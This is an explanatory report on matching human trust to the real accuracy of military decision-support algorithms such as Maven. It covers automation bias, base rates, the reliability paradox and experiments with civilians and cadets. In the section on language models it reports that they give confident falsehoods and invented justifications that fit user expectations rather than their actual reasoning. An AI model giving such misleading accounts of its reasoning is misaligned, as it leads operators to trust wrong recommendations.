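# Matching human trust to the real effectiveness of military decision-support algorithms

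## What does it mean for trust in a military algorithm to match its effectiveness?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends an action and leaves a human to accept or reject the result. Different systems identify objects in imagery, nominate targets, suggest weapons for them, or propose a whole course of action to a commander's staff. The advice helps only people who know roughly how good it is, because others may trust it too much and pass along its mistakes, or trust it too little and reject correct advice. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have worked on matching trust to effectiveness since at least the 1980s, and military writers have adopted most of their vocabulary.

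The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, is the best-known example. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other feeds, and runs computer-vision algorithms on them to help soldiers find and choose targets (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Yellow boxes on the screen mark possible targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender proposes a weapon for each target (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Once a human approves, the software sends the fire order to an artillery unit (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). A Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, with the war against Iran driving much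 of the growth (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a study of military uses of AI, cites a common definition of trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, what the analyst does with the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on its users. The part of trustworthiness that matters most here is actual effectiveness, which is how often, and how usefully, the system is right at a given task under given conditions. Perceived effectiveness is how effective its users believe it to be.

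A person's attitude towards an algorithm can easily differ from their behaviour. An analyst who distrusts the software may still accept its box because only forty seconds remain to decide, and another who trusts it completely may check every box because regulations demand it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

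*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Misuse leads people to stop monitoring the automation properly or skews their decisions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each failure. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Military researchers adopted both terms early. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often misuse and disuse automation.

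Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance most strongly when a system is too complicated for anyone to understand completely, as most military software is. They described appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

- **Calibration** is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a system goes from excellent to poor when fog comes in and the user's trust hardly moves, resolution is low.
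- **Specificity** concerns what the trust attaches to. An analyst with high functional specificity trusts Maven's vehicle detector and its weapon recommender to different degrees, where a less discerning colleague simply trusts "Maven". Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time: trust can follow changes from hour to hour, or only a slowly built reputation.

Trust can also match effectiveness by luck. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report a stricter condition from the literature, under which trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Calibrated trust has to change when effectiveness changes, but an officer who trusts an aid to the right degree because the interface looks professional will go on trusting it after a bad software update.

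### The gap in a given condition

Effectiveness varies with weather, terrain, sensor angle, type of target and whatever the enemy does to hide. Soldiers working on Maven told Probasco that they had seen an algorithm's performance degrade as the weather shifted, and a report from CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. So the useful quantity is a gap for each condition. Write $A(c)$ for actual effectiveness in condition $c$ and $P(c)$ for perceived effectiveness:

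$$G(c) = P(c) - A(c)$$

A positive gap is what Mayer calls overtrust, and a negative one is distrust.

The gap describes beliefs, so to predict behaviour we need a third number, $H(c)$, for how often the operator would be right without help. Suppose for now that all mistakes are equally serious and that the operator judges their own ability correctly. A sensible operator then follows the aid when $P(c)$ is above $H(c)$ and ignores it otherwise. Over-reliance occurs when the operator believes the aid is more accurate than they are but it is actually less accurate, so that $A(c) < H(c) < P(c)$. People usually call this automation bias when the advice comes from a machine. Algorithm aversion, the rejection of algorithmic advice that should have been accepted, is the reverse, with $P(c) < H(c) < A(c)$.

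Many gaps between an operator's trust in an aid and its real accuracy do no harm to the decision at hand. An operator who is right 80% of the time should follow an aid that is right 95% of the time, and will still follow it if they think it is right 99% of the time. Even an operator who judges the aid's accuracy correctly may rely on it poorly, because people also misjudge themselves. An operator who is right 80% of the time but believes the figure is 90% will reject an aid that they correctly rate at 85%, although it is more accurate than they are.

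A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as confirming a yellow box around a school bus. An omission error is failing to act because no alert came, such as passing over a launcher that the software didn't box. A box and the absence of a box are different kinds of evidence, so trust in each should be compared with its own effectiveness. Suppose a detector's boxes are right nine times in ten, but it misses three in every ten launchers. An analyst who has seen many correct boxes may conclude that the detector is excellent and stop searching the rest of the image. That analyst trusts the boxes about the right amount but trusts the blank areas far too much.

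Neither kind of error proves by itself that a person's trust was wrong. Someone who follows an aid for good reasons, when it is right 95% of the time, will still be wrong about five times in a hundred.

### Why a correct average is not enough

A hypothetical aid is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 70% in clutter, where buildings, vegetation or other vehicles crowd the image. The two conditions are equally common. The operator alone is right 80% of the time in both.

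| Who decides, and how | Clear | Clutter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Operator who knows only the aid's average, and always follows it | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Operator who knows both figures, and follows the aid only in clear conditions | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

The aid averages 82.5% and the operator alone scores 80%, so an operator who knows only the aid's average follows it everywhere and scores 82.5%. An operator who knows the aid's accuracy both in clutter and outside it ignores the aid in clutter and scores 87.5%, making 125 mistakes per thousand decisions instead of 175. The operator who knows only the average therefore gains a third of the 7.5 points the aid could add.

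If a researcher asked the first operator how often the aid is right, the operator would answer "82.5%" and appear perfectly calibrated. But the operator underestimates the aid by 12.5 points in clear conditions and overestimates it by 12.5 points in clutter. These errors cancel, so the overall figure doesn't reveal the operator's lack of resolution.

Only the gap in clutter lowers accuracy. In clear conditions the operator underrates the aid by 12.5 points, but still follows it because 82.5% is above their own 80%. An operator who believed the aid to be right 85% of the time in clear conditions and 75% in clutter would be wrong about both numbers and still score 87.5%. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as an exact match with a system's capabilities, and treat the absence of misuse and disuse as the sign of it. The example suggests that people can avoid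 both without an exact match. Fairly rough beliefs are enough, provided that people judge correctly in each condition whether the aid is more accurate than they are.

If the unit moves somewhere more cluttered, so that clear conditions make up only 30% of cases, the aid's average accuracy falls to 77.5%. An operator who knows only this new average now ignores the aid everywhere and scores 80%, while one who knows the aid's accuracy in each condition scores 84.5%. The first operator stops using the aid once clear conditions drop below 40% of cases. The same gap in knowledge therefore leads to misuse in one place and disuse in another, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that some operators are over-trusting and others sceptical by nature.

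The arithmetic assumes that the operator can recognise clutter and can do the task without the aid. Counting some mistakes as more serious than others, since striking a bus differs from missing a launcher, would shift the point at which following the aid makes sense but would not change the definition of the gap. The example also assumes that nothing about an individual recommendation indicates whether it is wrong. Much of the difficulty in measuring calibration comes from relaxing that assumption.

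### How researchers measure calibration

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire that has people rate their trust in the system, their confidence or the system's usefulness. These ratings are hard to use here because researchers can't calculate the gap by subtracting 70% from a score of five out of seven, and a single rating of a whole system can't measure resolution. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. It is better to ask how often the person thinks the aid is right in clutter, and then how often in clear conditions, because researchers can compare those answers directly with test results.

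The other approach is to watch what people do. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first answered alone, then saw the aid's advice and could change their answer. This procedure yields several measures.

- The **agreement fraction** is the share of final answers that match the aid's.
- The **switch fraction** is the share of initial disagreements in which the person went over to the aid's answer.
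- **Relative AI reliance** looks only at cases where the person began wrong and the aid was right, and gives the share in which the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance** looks only at cases where the person began right and the aid was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm.

The two relative measures account for who was correct, which agreement and switching do not. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose four operators each judge the same 100 cluttered images, answering yes or no. As before, the aid is right on 70 images and each operator's first answer is right on 80. If each operator's mistakes are independent of the aid's, both are right on 56 images and both are wrong on 6. Only the operator is right on 24, and only the aid is right on 14.

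| Operator | Agreement | Switching | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Never changes an answer | 62% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Switches in half of disagreements, at random | 81% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Switches in half of disagreements, with some judgement | 81% | 50% | 86% | 71% | 85% |

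The last two operators have the same agreement and switching rates, but their accuracy differs by ten percentage points. The operator with judgement switched in 12 of the 14 cases where the aid was right and in only 7 of the 24 where it was wrong. Within a single condition, this operator was 85% accurate, better than both the aid (70%) and the operator alone (80%). The two-condition example assumed this could not happen, so its better-informed operator beat both only overall, by following the aid in one condition and ignoring it in the other. Raees and Papangelis treat this ability to tell correct from incorrect advice, case by case, as the core of appropriate reliance.

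Over-reliance has no settled measure. Under what the review calls the traditional view, it means ending up with the aid's wrong answer. The operator who never changes an answer does that on 6 of the aid's 30 mistakes, a rate of 20%, despite ignoring the aid throughout. The review also gives a formula that counts only correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, which gives the same operator a rate of zero.

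Grading people case by case can also make well-placed trust look misplaced. In clear conditions, the operator who knows both figures has a 95% accurate aid and no way to tell which recommendations are wrong. The best policy is to follow all of them, but this yields a relative self-reliance of zero, which looks like excessive deference. A low score is evidence of misplaced trust only if the operator could have spotted the mistakes, or if the aid was worse than the operator in that condition. It therefore seems wise to report these rates separately for each condition, alongside the aid's accuracy and the operator's unaided accuracy.

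These measurements are harder to make with operational data. A display like Maven's puts the box on the image from the start, so the analyst never records an independent first answer, which is needed to compute switching and both relative measures. A unit can easily log how often its analysts accept recommendations, but a 95% acceptance rate could come from attentive users of a superb aid or from users of a mediocre aid who have stopped checking its output.

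### The 2026 criticisms

Many studies nonetheless treat agreement as evidence of trust, or even of well-placed trust. Benk and Sokol observe that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people follow the AI's predictions. The typical experiment varies the system's performance and checks whether reliance changes with it. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude that trust ratings, agreement and switching do not show whether people rely on the system appropriately. They also note that the evidence is narrow. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices (mostly paid online workers), and most measured isolated choices with a fixed correct answer rather than reliance that develops over weeks of use. Establishing how far these findings apply to military personnel requires separate evidence.

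Benk and Sokol question whether calibration should be a general goal. They argue that calibration assumes that somebody knows the correct answer, that the standard of correctness does not change, and that the options and objectives are already settled. They call such problems "small-world". In "large-world" problems, people do not know all the options or possible outcomes, and may still be working out what they want. Following an AI's advice is also only one way of handling uncertainty. An analyst looking at a doubtful box can accept it, reject it, wait, or ask for another drone pass, and even perfectly calibrated trust in the detector is not enough to determine which of these is wise.

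How serious this problem is depends on the task. There is a correct answer to whether the object in the box is a missile launcher, even if nobody learns it until later, and Benk and Sokol themselves accept that calibration is a useful aim for well-specified problems. The standard does change in practice. When Probasco studied Maven's developers, they were working with the army in 90-day revision cycles, and $A(c)$ may change with each release. It therefore needs to be measured repeatedly, but the concept of calibration still holds.

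The objection is much stronger for proposed courses of action. There is often no agreed standard for whether a plan was "right", and no one can observe how the enemy would have responded to a plan the commander rejected. Users might still learn how effective the software is at some of the predictions within a plan. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from those that involve human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A staff can check how often the software correctly estimates a convoy's travel time on wet roads, but has no comparable way to check the software's prediction that the defenders will withdraw when the convoy arrives.

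## Why do perceived and actual effectiveness drift apart?

A system can get worse while its users' opinion of it stays the same. Users can also misjudge a system that has not changed, because the evidence they see is limited and selective.

### Why a test score may not describe the field

A test score measures actual effectiveness for the mix of conditions in the test. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not do well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Conditions can also change over time. Models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. For a military detector, the change might be a snowfall or a replacement camera.

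Probasco and colleagues caution that operators do not always notice the decline easily. One reason is that a wrong answer often looks just like a right one to the analyst, who sees the same yellow box in both cases. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical software, a normally reliable model may still make confident wrong predictions when given a case unlike its training data.

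Unlike software that reads hospital scans, a military detector faces opponents who benefit from its mistakes. Adversaries hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, which leaves developers few examples to train on, and some adversaries are good at active deception. An enemy who discovers that a certain net or decoy fools the detector will presumably use more of them, so the detector will more often face conditions in which it performs poorly. A test score from spring may be out of date by autumn because the enemy has changed its behavior.

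An algorithm can work perfectly and still give a bad recommendation if its data is out of date, because software that matches an object to an old database entry repeats any errors in that entry. In the opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) connects this problem with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Updates cause a less obvious kind of drift. Suppose an update takes the hypothetical aid from the previous section from 95% to 99% accuracy in clear conditions, and from 70% to 68% in clutter. If the two conditions are equally common, average accuracy rises from 82.5% to 83.5%, and the developer can truthfully announce an improvement. That announcement gives an operator working in a cluttered town a reason to trust the aid more, even though it has become slightly less accurate there.

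### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even when a system performs in the field exactly as it did in the test, its users can still badly misjudge its alerts if they ignore the base rate, the share of all objects that really are hostile.

If 20 of 1,000 objects are hostile and a system classifies 95% of both hostile and harmless objects correctly, it flags 19 of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28%, are right. A user who hears that the system is "95% accurate" and expects 95% of its alerts to be right overestimates that share by 67 percentage points.

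Write $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for the share of hostile objects that the system flags, and $f$ for the share of harmless objects that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are right is then

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$ throughout, only the base rate differs between the rows of this table.

| Hostile objects per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
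|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

Developers who test a detector on equal numbers of missile launchers and lorries can correctly find that 95% of its alerts are right. That figure is of little use to an analyst scanning a province where one vehicle in fifty is a launcher. Among 1,000 vehicles there, the detector would wrongly flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about two.

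Alerts that are right 28% of the time are still useful. They cut the search from 1,000 objects to 68 and raise the chance that a flagged object is hostile from 2% to 28%. An alert is therefore a good reason to send a drone for a closer look, but a very poor reason to fire. Of the 932 objects without an alert, only one is hostile, so the system is right about 99.9% of them.

The base rate also changes during a campaign. If the unit destroys ten of the 20 launchers and nothing else changes, the share of alerts that are right falls from 28% to about 16%. Analysts who learned in the first week how often alerts were right would trust them too much by the third.

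### What a run of correct answers proves

Users who have no accuracy figure from testing, or don't believe the one they have, learn how accurate the system is from experience. A user who starts with no idea how good it is might treat every accuracy between 0% and 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). By Bayes's rule, the expected accuracy after $n$ correct recommendations and no wrong ones is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Forty correct recommendations in a row would therefore raise the user's estimate to 41/42, or about 98%.

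A system that is right 95% of the time will get forty cases in a row right with probability $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. If a hundred analysts each judge forty separate cases with such a system, about 13 of them will see no mistakes. These analysts will overestimate the system even though they reasoned correctly from what they saw, and their stories may be the ones that persuade everyone else.

Forty correct recommendations in a row are weak evidence that errors are rare. A system that is wrong 7% of the time still has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of producing such a run, so the user cannot rule out an error rate of about 7% with 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 correct recommendations in a row. The run also covers only the conditions in which the user worked, and a run of any length in clear weather does not show how the aid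 performs in clutter.

The calculation also assumes that the user finds out whether each recommendation was right. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) observes that operators can in principle verify a machine's identification of an enemy vehicle. But this may be difficult after a strike, for example if the wreckage is somewhere nobody on the unit's side can reach.

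Suppose users discover only one in five of the system's mistakes and count the rest as successes. A system that is right 90% of the time then seems to be right 98% of the time, and the chance of seeing no mistakes in forty cases rises from 1.5% to 45%. More experience does not help, because after ten thousand cases a user will still believe the 98% figure and be very sure of it.

Missing feedback also lets distrust persist. An analyst who dismisses a box that the system marked on an image may never learn that it contained a launcher. Analysts who use the system less have fewer chances to discover that their distrust was mistaken.

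### Why one visible failure can lower trust too far

Suppose the forty-first recommendation is badly wrong. The same rule gives 41/43, or about 95%, so the user should lower their estimate by a little over two percentage points. People often react more strongly. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) discusses work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which found that people often use an algorithm less after they see it make a mistake.

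Perceived and actual effectiveness probably drift apart partly because failures are more visible than successes. A strike on the wrong vehicle leads to an inquiry and a story that everyone in the unit knows, while forty correct boxes lead to neither. The drift is worse when users don't judge the aid separately for each condition (poor resolution). If the aid failed on the first cluttered image the user saw it handle, the failure is strong evidence about clutter and weak evidence about clear conditions. A user with a separate uniform prior for clutter would now expect the aid to be right there about a third of the time, and would still expect 98% elsewhere. But a user who holds a single opinion of "the system" has to lower it for every condition.

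A sharp drop in trust after a failure is sometimes correct, though. If the algorithm failed because last night's update broke something, or because the enemy has found a decoy that works, the forty earlier successes are weak evidence of how it will perform tomorrow. How far trust should fall depends on the cause of the failure, which operators often don't know at the time.

Some evidence suggests that people also react too little to an AI's mistakes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to such mistakes. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants' reported trust fell modestly and their reliance fell even less. Fike and colleagues add that users may blame a failure on passing circumstances and so disengage more slowly.

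These findings conflict less than they appear to, because reported trust differs from reliance and the experiments gave people different choices. But given these findings, it is unsafe to predict that a unit will abandon its software after a bad strike.

### The reliability paradox

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. As Pfaff summarises the argument, users stay alert when a system fails often, but come to see checking as wasted effort when it rarely fails. Their attention wanders, and over time they may lose the skill to spot mistakes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise says that people are least likely to catch an imperfect system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift.

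The argument combines a claim about attention with a claim about harm, and the harm does not follow automatically. If the system makes errors at rate $e$ and the user catches a share $d$ of them, the rate of errors that get through is

$$U = e\,(1-d)$$

Suppose an aid is wrong in ten cases out of 100, and a wary user catches seven of the ten errors, so three get through. The developers then halve the error rate, but the user relaxes and catches only one of the remaining five, so four get through, one more than before. If the developers had cut the error rate to two in 100, at most two errors could have got through, even if the user had stopped checking. An improvement therefore makes results worse when it leads people to check less but doesn't remove enough errors to compensate. These numbers are invented, and the range of improvements that would make results worse has to be measured for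 a real aid.

It also matters how well users perform without the algorithm. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, reports that most research shows better overall performance with decision support, even though it introduces new errors that people often fail to recognise.

A high average reliability can hide the conditions where trust is most misplaced. If a detector's failures all come from one condition, such as a new type of camouflage, users will meet a whole series of errors when that condition appears, and the detector won't be reliable at all during that series. Users who learned to relax during months of good performance will still be paying only as much attention as the old conditions required.

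The difficulty of checking a system's output also seems to matter. Human-factors researchers had mostly thought that automation bias arose when people did several jobs at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found the bias in single tasks too, typically diagnostic tasks in which verifying the automation took a lot of mental work. They suggest that the common factor is cognitive load, or how much mental effort a decision demands. Their evidence concerns the difficulty of checking, not reliability, but the two could easily combine, since most people will check less if checking is laborious and almost never finds an error.

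The evidence on workload is mixed. Lyell and Coiera call the literature fragmented and say that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed how often they did so. Giving an analyst fewer images may therefore not by itself make them check more carefully.

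### The Wharton experiments and the effect of a time limit

Shaw and Nave, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in which they secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. Their January 2026 preprint describes "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a correct one that takes some thought. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the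 chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

The first experiment compared 121 people who had no assistant with 238 who did.

| | No assistant | Assistant correct | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| How often those who consulted it followed it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct final answers, all participants | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

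People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Those with access to it were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

The figures are compatible with sensible participants who had been misled about the assistant's effectiveness, as well as with careless ones. Participants were used to chatbots that rarely get such questions wrong, and the researchers had covertly changed the conditions. In the first two experiments nobody told participants which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, slightly above what people managed alone, so access to an assistant that was wrong half the time did not, on balance, make the group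 less accurate. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational.

Participants who reported more trust in AI consulted the assistant more and followed its wrong answers more often. Those who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability followed its wrong answers less often. In a third experiment, adding small payments and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they still followed it more than half the time.

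The second experiment tested time pressure by giving 228 people 30 seconds per question and another 257 people as long as they liked. The time limit cut accuracy on a question answered without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%, counting participants who ran out of time as wrong. People with the time limit did not follow the assistant's wrong answers more often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the limit), and they followed its correct answers less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%). There was no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how well people told good advice from bad.

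Another figure from the same paper has been more widely repeated. Gupta writes that the 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. That figure comes from a pooled analysis of all three experiments, which estimated an odds ratio of 3.19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost none to a nearly tenfold increase in the odds.

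The ratio also compares only people who adopted the wrong answer with people who rejected it and then found the correct one. Under time pressure, the second group shrank by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2% of the cases in which people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. The share who rejected the advice but still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%, so the share who adopted the wrong answer rose by only about 4 points. The odds tripled mainly because people who rejected bad advice no longer had time to work out the correct answer themselves.

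Time pressure lowers $H(c)$, the accuracy of the person alone, so more aids become worth following. Participants who used the assistant regularly got 71.3% right under the time limit when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 32.6% for people working alone. The comparison is loose because the regular users were self-selected. Quickly accepting the assistant's answer may be the best available policy for someone who can't do better in thirty seconds. But a person who does this can't act as an independent check on the software, even if the procedure manual assumes they can.

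Wharton's participants were civilians who solved puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer, in one short session with no lives at stake. The experiments are good evidence that people can trust an aid without noticing it has become unreliable, but much weaker evidence of how often trained targeting staff would follow a bad recommendation.

### When everyone relies on the same advice

Military organisations usually put several people between a recommendation and a strike, partly so that one will catch what another misses. If three reviewers each independently catch half of the errors, one error in eight gets past all of them. If the second and third look only at the first reviewer's approval, half get through. Each reviewer can believe that somebody else has done the checking, and none feels fully responsible for the result.

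A shared aid can make reviewers less independent, and extra reviewers less useful, even when everybody looks at the evidence. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), a preprint, reports experiments in which an AI gave people deliberately misleading guidance. When the guidance arrived instantly, people complied with it, and pooling a team's answers did not raise accuracy above 74.1%. When the guidance was delayed, people had already formed their own view. Individual accuracy was still only 61.1%, but team members' mistakes were less alike, and pooling the answers of teams of eight raised accuracy to 100%.

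Organisations may also check a system's output less because the system is fast. Probasco and colleagues warn that the expected savings in time and staff can lead to hasty or under-resourced decisions and pressure commanders to do more with fewer people. A headquarters that cuts analysts because its software is good then depends on the software staying effective, and it cannot easily reverse the cuts when that effectiveness drops.

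### What fluent language models change

An analyst can check a doubtful box drawn around an object by looking at the image, but checking a one-paragraph summary of 200 intelligence reports means going back to the reports, which is the work the summary saved. Language models therefore tend to produce output that takes real effort to verify, the kind for which Lyell and Coiera found automation bias.

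Fluent prose also gives readers fewer signs that something is wrong. Probasco and colleagues note that language models produce confident falsehoods and made-up justifications for their recommendations. These justifications tend to match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. Probasco and colleagues also cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A convincing explanation may therefore raise perceived effectiveness without changing actual effectiveness.

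Studies of doctors suggest that expertise does not fully protect people from misplaced trust. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work less taxing with the AI, even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Overall, their confidence matched their accuracy less well with the AI, and it rose without justification in about a third of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when the language model they used was wrong.

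Researchers know less about why this happens. A common suggestion is that people trust a chatbot because it converses like a person, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause the behaviour they observed. The speed of the answers, the effort they save or the chatbot's past successes might also explain that behaviour.

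Trust is also harder to match to effectiveness when one system performs many tasks. A vehicle detector does one thing, so forty correct detections are at least some evidence about the next one. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, searches the literature, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands to a vehicle. They expect operators to push such a system into tasks that nobody has tested. Good summaries are poor evidence that its plans will be good, but both appear in the same interface and the same assured tone, so a user may not notice that the task has changed. This makes it harder to maintain specificity, the ability to trust one function more than another.

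A plan's outcome is also unreliable feedback on the software that proposed it. Pfaff notes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. If a model proposes a plan with a 70% chance of success and every alternative is worse, the plan still has a 30% chance of failing. A commander who judges the software by that one failure learns to distrust good advice, and one who gets lucky with a bad plan learns to trust bad advice.

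## Do military personnel trust algorithms too much or too little?

Legal and ethical writing on military AI often assumes that soldiers will defer to a targeting algorithm so heavily that their approval becomes a formality. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that writers repeat this claim without evidence, and that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Four recent experiments on military personnel partly support him, because none found heavy deference to an algorithm. They are much weaker evidence that the personnel trusted algorithms the right amount. In two of them, the advice was right only half the time, so ignoring it was the best policy. The other two measured willingness to approve strikes and stated trust, which don't show whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

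### A little knowledge of AI

The largest study in this line of research used civilians. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. They published the results in 2024 as *Bending the automation bias curve*. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

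Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias, or over-reliance on the algorithm, was mainly a problem among people with a little background in AI. This pattern is like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject are more overconfident than those who know nothing or those who know a lot. If the pattern holds in armies, a one-hour introduction to AI could leave soldiers more prone to automation bias than no introduction.

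That conclusion needs some caution because participants' backgrounds were not randomly assigned, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. The measure of background also reflects exposure more than understanding. Horowitz and Kahn gave 40% of the weight to experience (such as programming or using AI applications), 40% to familiarity (such as following AI news) and only 20% to two factual questions. They chose the low weight because the questions were hard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered them correctly. The top of the curve therefore represents people with a lot of exposure to AI, very few of whom could show that they knew how it works.

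### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They emailed the 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

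Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds and with parts of the aircraft obscured. In each scored round, they gave a first answer, saw advice, and then confirmed or changed their answer. Half of the advice was wrong. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and could not revise their answers.

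In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in the easier rounds where the adviser was an algorithm.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
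| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as rejecting the algorithm's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets made less than half as many commission errors per round as civilians. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. In that analysis, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following the wrong advice (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

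The adjusted figures probably understate the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice can only make people abandon a correct answer if they started with one, and cadets did so more often. If first answers were as accurate in the scored rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned a correct answer in about one in nine cases where wrong advice contradicted it, and civilians in about one in three. First answers were probably less accurate in the scored rounds, since the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing.

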